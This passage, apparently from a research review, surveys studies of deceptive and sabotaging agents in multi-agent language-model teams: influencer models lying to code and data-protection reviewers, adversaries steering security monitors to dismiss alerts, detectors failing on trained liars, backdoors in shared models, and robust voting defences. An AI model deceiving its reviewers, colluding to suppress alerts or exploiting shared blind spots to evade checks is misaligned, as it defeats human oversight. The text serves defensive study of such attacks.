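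The researchers told the influencer to use persuasion, deception or coercion (only persuasion in the research environment). For the reviews and the negotiation, they paired six influencer models with three target models, and usually ran each scenario 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. Their main measure for the reviews is

effect = approval rate with the instruction − approval rate without it.

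A positive effect means that the target approved more bad proposals when the influencer had the instruction than when it didn't, and a negative effect means that the target approved fewer. The measure includes runs in which the influencer refused. Smith and colleagues also report a version limited to genuine attempts, but it has the usual problem with dropping refusals, which is that it selects runs by how the influencer behaved.

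These are the effects of deception in two of the environments, in percentage points:

| Influencer | Data protection: Sonnet 4.6 | Data protection: GPT-5.4 Mini | Data protection: Gemma 4 | Code: Sonnet 4.6 | Code: GPT-5.4 Mini | Code: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +11.0 | +61.0 | +78.7 | +47.5 | +27.5 | +53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.3 | −1.7 | +0.3 | −2.0 | +17.0 | +21.0 |
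| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.0 | +83.0 | +85.0 | +11.0 | +14.0 | +59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6.7 | +82.3 | +61.3 | +62.5 | +36.5 | +42.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | −6.3 | +55.3 | +26.7 | +16.5 | +6.5 | +33.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.3 | +79.7 | +65.7 | +45.5 | +38.0 | +35.5 |

In the data-protection review, the target mattered most. Gemini's lies got 85 points more approvals from Gemma but 10 points fewer from Sonnet. Applying the formula above to these 18 effects, differences between targets account for about 56% of the variation, differences between influencers for 28%, and the interaction for 16%. Without Sonnet as an influencer, the targets' share rises to 84%. (Sonnet refused in 69% of its deception runs across the three review environments, which explains most of its poor results.)

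How hard Sonnet is to deceive seems to depend on the task. In the code review, GPT-5.4 raised Sonnet's approvals by 62.5 points, and the hardest target to deceive, averaged over all six influencers, was GPT-5.4 Mini. The difference may come from what the documents cover. Influencers in the code review often made claims about how the software was deployed, which no document confirmed or contradicted, so a reviewer couldn't catch them by checking the documents carefully.

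The ranking of influencers also depended on the target. In the code review, Gemini was the most effective influencer against Gemma and the second least effective against Sonnet. Smith and colleagues found no clear leader overall.

Same-model tests would have been badly misleading here. Sonnet's effect on itself in the code review was −2.0 points, which makes it look immune to deception, but the effect was this low partly because the Sonnet influencer often refused. In the few runs where it did deceive, the effect was about 28 points, still less than half of what GPT-5.4 achieved.

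The research environment contains a real version of the invented table. The effects are changes in the share of runs in which a grading model judged that the target had moved substantially towards the influencer's direction:

| Influencer | Target: Sonnet 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +62.3 | +59.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Sonnet could redirect both itself and GPT-5.4 Mini, while GPT-5.4 Mini could redirect neither, so almost all of the difference in their results comes from the attacker. Testing each model only against itself would give effects of 62.3 points for Sonnet and −0.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini, which would make GPT-5.4 Mini look far more robust. Other pairs in this environment showed a large interaction between attacker and target. Claude Opus 4.7 had an effect of 66.7 points on Sonnet but only 3.9 on Grok 4.1 Fast.

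A negative effect doesn't always mean that the target came out ahead. In the meeting negotiation, the influencer scores 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. Without the instruction to persuade, the agents nearly always settled on an acceptable time. Adding it barely changed the influencer's average score overall, but the effect was −0.465 for Gemini against Sonnet and +0.315 for Gemini against GPT-5.4 Mini. Sonnet tended to offer a compromise, which the influencer turned down, and both sides left without a meeting, an outcome that would suit a saboteur trying to disrupt the team.

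The positive effects in the reviews are somewhat inflated because an instructed influencer could keep arguing after a rejection, which gave the target more chances to approve, while runs without the instruction ended at the target's first decision. Across the three review environments, the effect of deception was 5 points at the target's first reply and 31 by the end. Results for individual pairs are also noisy, and an effect in a single pair had to be at least roughly 13 to 25 points for the study to detect it reliably. The influencers were prompted adversaries too, so these results show how much the effects depend on the models, but not how a misaligned agent would behave.

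### Cheaper designs

Testing every attacker-victim pair is expensive, so some researchers fix the attacker or the victim. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) uses a single attacker, GPT-5.6 Luna, against 18 victim models, and counts only answers that the victim first got right and then changed. A weak model's ordinary mistakes therefore don't count as successful attacks. This is a fair way to compare the victims against that attacker, but their ranking might be different with another attacker.

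*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) keeps the team's structure fixed and changes its backbone model, which separates the effect of the model from that of the structure. This would separate the model's effect on attack from its effect on defence only if the malicious agents kept the same model throughout.

Using several attackers also reveals more weaknesses. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) paired three attacking models with three defending ones. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. But they had three times as many attempts, so some of the gain may have come from trying more often.

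It might be easier to generalise about which kinds of attack are most dangerous than about which models are safest. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a simulated healthcare assistant under adversarial pressure on three models. The models differed in overall robustness, but challenges to authority and emotional manipulation caused the most unethical behaviour in all three.

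In BAD-ACTS, Nöther and colleagues describe the results for different kinds of harm as largely consistent across models, but there are large exceptions. Saboteurs succeeded in getting malware created in 89% of attempts with Mistral and 29% with Qwen3. For unauthorised purchases, the success rate was 29% with Mistral and 78% with Qwen3.

### Debates between different models

A team can also mix models. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, three agents answer a maths or science question and then revise their answers over several rounds after reading one another's. The main comparison is between a panel of three copies of one model, a panel in which a different honest model replaces one copy, and a panel in which that different model has orders to argue for a wrong answer. This is how accurate the original model's honest agents were at the end:

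| Original model | Added model | Three copies | Honest addition | Adversarial addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B (easier questions) | Gemma 2B | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Adding an honest agent helped in all three cases, but the damage from the adversary ranged from 20 points to almost nothing. An experimenter who used only GPT-4.1 would have concluded that the adversary was practically harmless.

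The paper concentrates on a different measure, the share of changed answers that end up wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, this was 89.1% with three copies, 35.2% with the honest addition and 90.0% with the adversary. The honest model therefore improves the figure by 53.9 points and the adversary worsens it by only 0.9. From these numbers the paper calculates a break-even probability:

gain from an honest addition / (gain from an honest addition + loss from an adversarial one) = 53.9 / 54.8 = 98.4%.

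Adding an unknown model would then be worthwhile unless it was almost certain to be malicious.

That is far too optimistic. In the panel of three copies, the Llama agents seldom changed their answers, and when they did, it was usually for the worse. The adversary made them change much more often, and harmful changes rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of all first revisions. Using final accuracy in the same formula lowers the break-even probability to about 59% for Llama-3.1-70B and 34% for the small models, but raises it to about 96% for GPT-4.1.

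It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from diversity. The added gpt-oss-120b may simply be better at maths than Llama-3.1-70B, and the study did not test a panel with a different honest model of equal ability.

In a second experiment, the panel has one adversary and two honest agents, all running on the same model. The researchers then replace one of the honest agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They measure how often at least one honest agent ends up wrong on questions that both first got right. With Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement lowered this rate from 30.8% to 6.1% on maths questions. With GPT-4.1, it fell from 9.1% to 5.4% on the same maths questions and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science questions. These results are encouraging for mixed teams, but the lower rates count gpt-oss-120b as one of the two honest agents. Some of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b sticking to its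 own correct answers rather than protecting its teammate.

The rule for choosing adversaries limits how widely these results apply. The researchers included a model as an adversary in the main results only if it reliably gave a readable wrong answer in the first round. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no readable answer 24% of the time, often because it ran out of space while repeatedly checking its work, so they report it separately. The rule keeps failed attacks from being counted as resilience, which brings the results closer to s, the success rate of an adversary that complies. But it also means that the pattern "across families" covers only families that play the role well. Gemini's failures also weren't random, since it failed in all three repeats on 61 of the 66 questions where it failed at least once.

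The study provides little evidence about shared blind spots. The researchers usually created the wrong answer by altering the correct one, so the adversary could not choose a mistake that its own model tends to overlook. The quality of the adversary's argument also did not seem to matter. In a test on GPT-4.1, a wrong answer alone did about as much damage as a long fake derivation, perhaps because the other agents could check the maths. To find out whether sharing a model with its teammates helps an adversary, researchers would have to let it choose its own errors and test them on teammates from its own model family and from others.

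## Which conclusions about resilience are likely to hold in real deployments?

Conclusions about how honest agents handle wrong messages should transfer better to real deployments than conclusions about how the adversary behaved. The damage in a prompted-adversary experiment depends on which wrong messages the adversary sends and on what the honest agents do with them. A hijacked or misaligned agent will probably send different messages, but the honest agents should behave much as they did in the experiment if the deployed team uses the same models, prompts and layout.

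The performance drop splits in the same way. Let q(m) be the share of trials in which adversary a sends wrong message m, and let L(S, m) be the points team S loses when it receives m. Then

D(S, a) = Σ q(m) × L(S, m), summed over all wrong messages m.

A different adversary changes q but not L. If team S loses fewer points than team T on every kind of wrong message, S is more resilient against any adversary. Otherwise the ranking depends on the adversary. Suppose a crude bug costs S nothing and T 10 points, while a subtle bug costs S 30 points and T 20. Against a saboteur whose bugs are 80% crude, S loses 6 points and T loses 12. Against one whose bugs are 80% subtle, S loses 24 and T loses 18. (The formula is a simplification, because a series of messages can persuade where each one alone would fail.)

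### Adversaries that argue and adversaries that don't

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, varied what the adversary said while keeping its actions the same. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B acted as security monitors, and each had to escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. They met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the monitors with adversaries that always chose to dismiss. "Argued" adversaries added a fixed, expert-sounding justification, while "silent" ones gave no reason.

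With three adversaries and an ambiguous alert, the honest agents' probability of dismissing it changed by this many percentage points:

| Adversaries | Honest agents' reasons hidden | Honest agents' reasons visible |
|---|---|---|
| Argued | +21.1 | −2.1 |
| Silent | +7.0 | +1.3 |

When the honest agents couldn't read one another's reasons, adversaries that gave no arguments had a third of the effect of those that did. Some of the harm therefore required no skill at deception, though both kinds of adversary had the title of senior expert, which may have helped them.

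In another test, a written policy forbade dismissing an alert with a missing audit record. Even with six adversaries among the twelve agents, the honest agents dismissed such an alert 1.1% of the time under silent pressure, the same rate as with no attack. The rate rose to 4.9% when the adversaries argued.

The quality of the deception seems to matter a lot when the evidence is ambiguous, and less when honest agents can check a claim against a clear rule. Experiments with clumsy prompted adversaries will therefore tend to underestimate the damage on ambiguous tasks. Even a clear right answer doesn't fully protect agents, since Ju and colleagues' trained insider persuaded one to get a simple sum wrong.

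These results come from one small model, with only four runs in each silent condition in the table and eight in each argued one. The prompt also told the agents that they would gain 100 points for matching their partner and lose 50 for differing, so they had been instructed to conform.

A follow-up experiment with six adversaries and a different borderline alert shows a problem with judging a defence by the performance drop alone. Letting honest agents see each other's reasons cut the effect of the attack from 14.0 points to 2.8. But it also raised the dismissal rate without any attack from 55.9% to 62.0%, closer to what the adversaries wanted. Under attack, the groups with visible reasons reached sustained mass dismissal slightly sooner on average, after 16.5 rounds instead of 19.7.

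### Does independent checking recover errors?

The confidence levels below are rough judgements, because nobody has run the deployment studies that would settle them.

Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of lost performance by telling agents to challenge each other and adding an inspector. These defenses work because an agent that didn't write the message gets a separate chance to notice the mistake. That depends mostly on the honest agents, so it should hold in real deployments.

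It fails if the checker has the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on nine models from seven families, which had to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for independent judges of the same quality and 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But a gap of 22 points is hard to attribute to that alone.

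A checker also needs access to evidence that has not been altered by the saboteur. A tester who sees only the coder's summary of the test results can do little to catch sabotage by the coder.

A checker with its own access to the evidence seems about 85% likely to recover some of the loss in a real team. The chance that it will recover close to 96% is lower, perhaps 15%, because that was the best result against saboteurs that had not learned what the inspector overlooks.

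### Do tasks with exact answers suffer most?

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, faulty agents lowered teams' scores by an average of 22.6 points on programming, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on comparing chatbot answers and 4.7 on translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a translation with one wrong word keeps most of its score. This difference depends little on the adversary, so the pattern should hold for other adversaries too.

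A good automatic test could change the ranking of tasks, because exact answers are the easiest to verify. In one of the teams, a compiler had already made syntax errors almost harmless. The ranking also depends on what the score measures. Huang and colleagues note that agents often overlook errors in subjective tasks because they have no firm standard of correctness. A saboteur who wants to slant a report in favour of one supplier might succeed more often than one who wants to break a program, and a general quality score might hardly change.

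It seems reasonable to be about 75% confident that exact tasks lose the most points when there are no automatic tests. There is much less reason to think that a malicious agent would do the most harm on those tasks.

### Are hierarchies more resilient than chains?

The best evidence against this claim comes from teams with no malicious agent. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks under these faults, while chains completed 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

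Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from the step where one agent passes its evidence to a verifier or decision-maker. When that message was lost, the flat teams' success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the other teams'. The flat teams had a second route for the evidence. When the fault hit an earlier step, the difference was below 0.7 points. Switching to a flat layout also made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, whereas switching to another language model did so for at most 4.5%.

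In the hierarchies that Zhou and colleagues tested, the decision-maker had no spare, honest debater to turn to, and they did no better than a chain. This fits the suspicion that the spare debater explains much of Huang and colleagues' result.

A hierarchy's resilience also depends heavily on whether the agent at the top is malicious. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups arranged as a star, with every agent connected to a central one, scored 94% on a safety benchmark when the malicious agents were at the edges. The paper lists this arrangement among the few that did well, but does not list a star with a malicious centre.

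The claim that hierarchies generally beat chains deserves no more than about 40% confidence. The claim that a team does better when its decision-maker can get the facts without going through the bad agent deserves about 85%, because it depends on how information reaches honest agents and hardly at all on the adversary's style. Lost messages are an imperfect substitute for lies, though, since the flat teams' advantage was smaller, about 42 points, when the evidence arrived corrupted than when it didn't arrive.

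### Do adversaries stall agreement more than they corrupt it?

Berdoz and colleagues found that even one Byzantine agent made successful agreement collapse, mostly through timeouts. But they had told the adversary that a timeout counted as a win. An adversary with a different aim would behave differently, so this conclusion can't be expected to hold in real deployments.

The arithmetic of voting carries over to real deployments. As long as stopping requires two thirds of the votes, any group with more than a third is certain to be able to block it, whatever its motive. There is perhaps a 25% chance that corruption is also rarer than stalling in real deployments. The adversaries in Magistrali and Shani's study had a preferred outcome, and honest agents moved towards it. A hijacker who wants a payment approved would gain nothing by stalling the vote.

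### Will published detection rates hold?

A detector's false-alarm rate should transfer to real deployments better than its hit rate, provided that the honest agents do similar work there. The hit rate depends on what the adversary does, whereas the false-alarm rate depends on what honest agents do.

A detector's published hit rate probably won't transfer to misaligned agents. Some lie detectors that worked well on models told to lie performed close to chance on models trained to lie. A published hit rate might hold to within a few percentage points for an agent that a hostile party has prompted much as the experimenters did, but the chance that it holds that closely for a misaligned agent is probably no more than 15%.

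### Defences that cover any adversary

Some claims of resilience seem to rest on adversaries that didn't try very hard. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports that groups solving school maths problems still reached consensus with up to six malicious members out of seven. One honest agent can't outvote six that keep lying, so some of the malicious agents had probably stopped.

Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee that covers anything the adversary might do. The simplest uses a median. Suppose five evaluators score two answers from 0 to 100, and two of the evaluators are dishonest:

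| | Honest scores | Dishonest scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 80, 85, 90 | 0, 0 | 51 | 80 |
| Bad answer | 20, 25, 30 | 100, 100 | 55 | 30 |

The bad answer has a higher mean score than the good one but a lower median. When two of the five evaluators lie, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores, whatever the liars report. If a third evaluator also lies, the good answer's median falls to 0 and the bad answer's rises to 100.

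The guarantee is weaker when honest evaluators disagree. Suppose three honest evaluators score the good answer 40, 85 and 90, and the bad answer 20, 25 and 60, respectively, so each prefers the good answer. With the same two liars, the median is 40 for the good answer and 60 for the bad one, so the bad answer wins.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) applies this idea to evaluators that score each answer on five criteria, so each evaluation is a point in five dimensions. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluations. If there were only one criterion, it would be the ordinary median.

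Its guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. If h honest evaluations all lie within distance r of some point, and there are f dishonest ones, with f smaller than h, the geometric median lies within

2hr / (h − f)

of that point, wherever the dishonest evaluations are. With eight honest evaluators and two dishonest ones, the limit is 2.7r. With six dishonest ones it is 8r, and with seven it is 16r, which may be too loose to be of any use. In Jo and Park's test on one question with eight honest evaluators, the right answer won until the seventh dishonest evaluator joined, although honest evaluators were still a majority.

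Agents that exchange messages without a central vote need a different method. W-MSR, an older algorithm for numbers, has each agent ignore up to F values above its own and up to F below, then average the rest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts W-MSR to text as Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the method Ju and colleagues tested. Since text has no highest or lowest value, each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers for correctness. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest.

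The guarantee assumes that no agent has more than F bad neighbours. Under that assumption, every answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. If the agent kept a bad answer that scored lower than that, it would already have discarded F answers scoring no higher. Those would also have come from bad neighbours, so the agent would have F + 1 bad neighbours, which the assumption rules out.

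The network must also have enough connections that it doesn't split into isolated parts when each agent discards F messages. Lee and colleagues therefore require it to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

One experiment compared SAC with CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. Four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked on competition maths problems alongside three adversaries that always claimed full confidence. The honest agents got every problem right on their own. After six rounds of discussion, their accuracy was 93% with SAC and 10% with CP-WBFT, which relies on all agents, including adversaries, to report their confidence honestly.

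But SAC's guarantee applies to answers' scores rather than their correctness, so a wrong answer that looks convincing gets a high score and passes the filter. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reliable scoring, and they tested only one kind of adversary, which repeated a weak model's answers. Ju and colleagues' trained insider lowered the success of a group using SAC, though in a different task.

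### A flaw shared by every copy

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of bad agents. That assumption may be realistic when one outsider hijacks one agent. It is much less safe when the agents run on the same model, because one flaw can make them all bad at once.

Suppose a team of seven agents can tolerate three bad ones, and each agent makes a serious mistake on 10% of tasks. If the mistakes are independent, four or more agents are wrong on only about 0.3% of tasks. If all seven are copies that make the same mistakes, they are all wrong on 10% of tasks, even though the average number of bad agents per task is 0.7 in both cases.

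Real copies can come close to the second case. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had copies of a model infer hidden facts about their teammates in cooperative tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, a copy was wrong 32% of the time, and all three observing copies were wrong together 16% of the time. With the more accurate Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11% and 9%. If the Opus copies' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together only about 0.15% of the time. Instead, when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong in about four cases out of five.

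Shared mistakes aren't always worse than independent ones. Beaumaster and Schrater point out that if two agents are each wrong 20% of the time and either mistake ruins the task, the task fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent but only 20% when they are fully shared. If one agent backs up the other, however, the task fails only when both are wrong, and sharing errors raises the failure rate from 4% to 20%. Votes and checks work as backups, so shared mistakes make them less reliable.

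Using different models helps less than one would hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

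A median can't remove an error that every model makes in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. Combining 15 models would have shrunk independent errors by a factor of 3.87, but on one set of questions the bias did not shrink at all.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and models may share deliberately harmful behaviour to a greater or lesser extent. An attacker's hidden text might affect one model and not another, but a backdoor in a shared model could make every copy fail together after years of apparently independent behaviour. Nobody could predict that failure from error rates in normal operation.

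*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this to systems in which agents vote on risky actions. Suppose that ten agents vote, up to three may be malicious, and an action needs seven approvals. A harmful action then needs at least four approvals from agents that are following the rules. But if seven rule-following agents share a model that misjudges the action, they can approve it without any malicious votes. The threshold has to be higher than the number of malicious agents plus the number of well-meaning agents that might make the same mistake. The paper suggests estimating the second number from data instead of assuming that agents with different names or providers are independent.

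The number of bad agents can also grow during a run. Chu notes that the classical theory assumes a fixed number, but compromise can spread from one agent to another. In the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in.

### Harm without a saboteur

The usual experiment also misses harm that honest agents cause by themselves. It measures how much performance drops between an honest team and a team with a malicious agent, so any harm the honest team already causes affects both scores and cancels out.

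Delegation is one possible source of such harm. In *Delegated Misalignment*, a user asks for something hazardous, and a principal agent can pass the work to a subordinate agent. Both usually run on the same model, and neither has malicious instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of the 49 tasks when it worked alone, but in a pair, the subordinate fully executed 77.6%. The rate for Qwen3-Max rose from 14.3% to 63.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 20.4% to 4.1% because the principal usually refused.

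The increase is probably smaller than it looks. "Full execution" means that the subordinate did everything it was asked, even if the principal had already removed the harmful part. GPT-5 principals passed on clearly harmful instructions in 2.0% of tasks, yet their subordinates counted as fully executing 36.7%. The principals also worked under deadlines or similar pressure, unlike the single agents. Without this pressure, DeepSeek's rate of full execution fell to 46.9%. Its rate of harmful instructions fell to 28.6%, slightly below the rate at which the model had complied on its own.

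Some of the harm does seem real, however. When GPT-5 subordinates had simulated tools, they made malicious tool calls in 34.7% of tasks, although only 10.2% of the principals' instructions were rated as harmful. Rewording a task can evidently hide its purpose without making it safe. An experiment with one corrupted agent and harmless tasks would not detect this kind of harm.

Conformity is another source. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of agents that repeatedly choose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely follows

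P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h measures its own preference.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, so it looks mildly well disposed in this test. But if 96.5% of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.93 and the same agent chooses the first opinion only 3.5% of the time. The group can therefore stay at 96.5% for a long time, even though every member prefers the first opinion. This state would disappear with a weaker tendency to conform or a stronger preference.

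De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on about 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. "Misaligned" here only means opposed to what the group would choose from an even start, and many of the pairs are political opinions, not harmful actions. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds.

A temporary attack can push a group into such a state. In one example, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. An attack that large is weak evidence of what a single saboteur could do. On another topic, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

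Magistrali and Shani found that their groups' average behaviour returned to about its original level when honest agents replaced the adversaries, even after 30 rounds of pressure. The groups may have recovered partly because of the model used, Llama-3.1-8B, which also didn't get stuck in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments on an opinion pair that trapped Gemma. An experimenter could test whether damage to a particular team lasts by removing the saboteur halfway through a run and letting the run continue.
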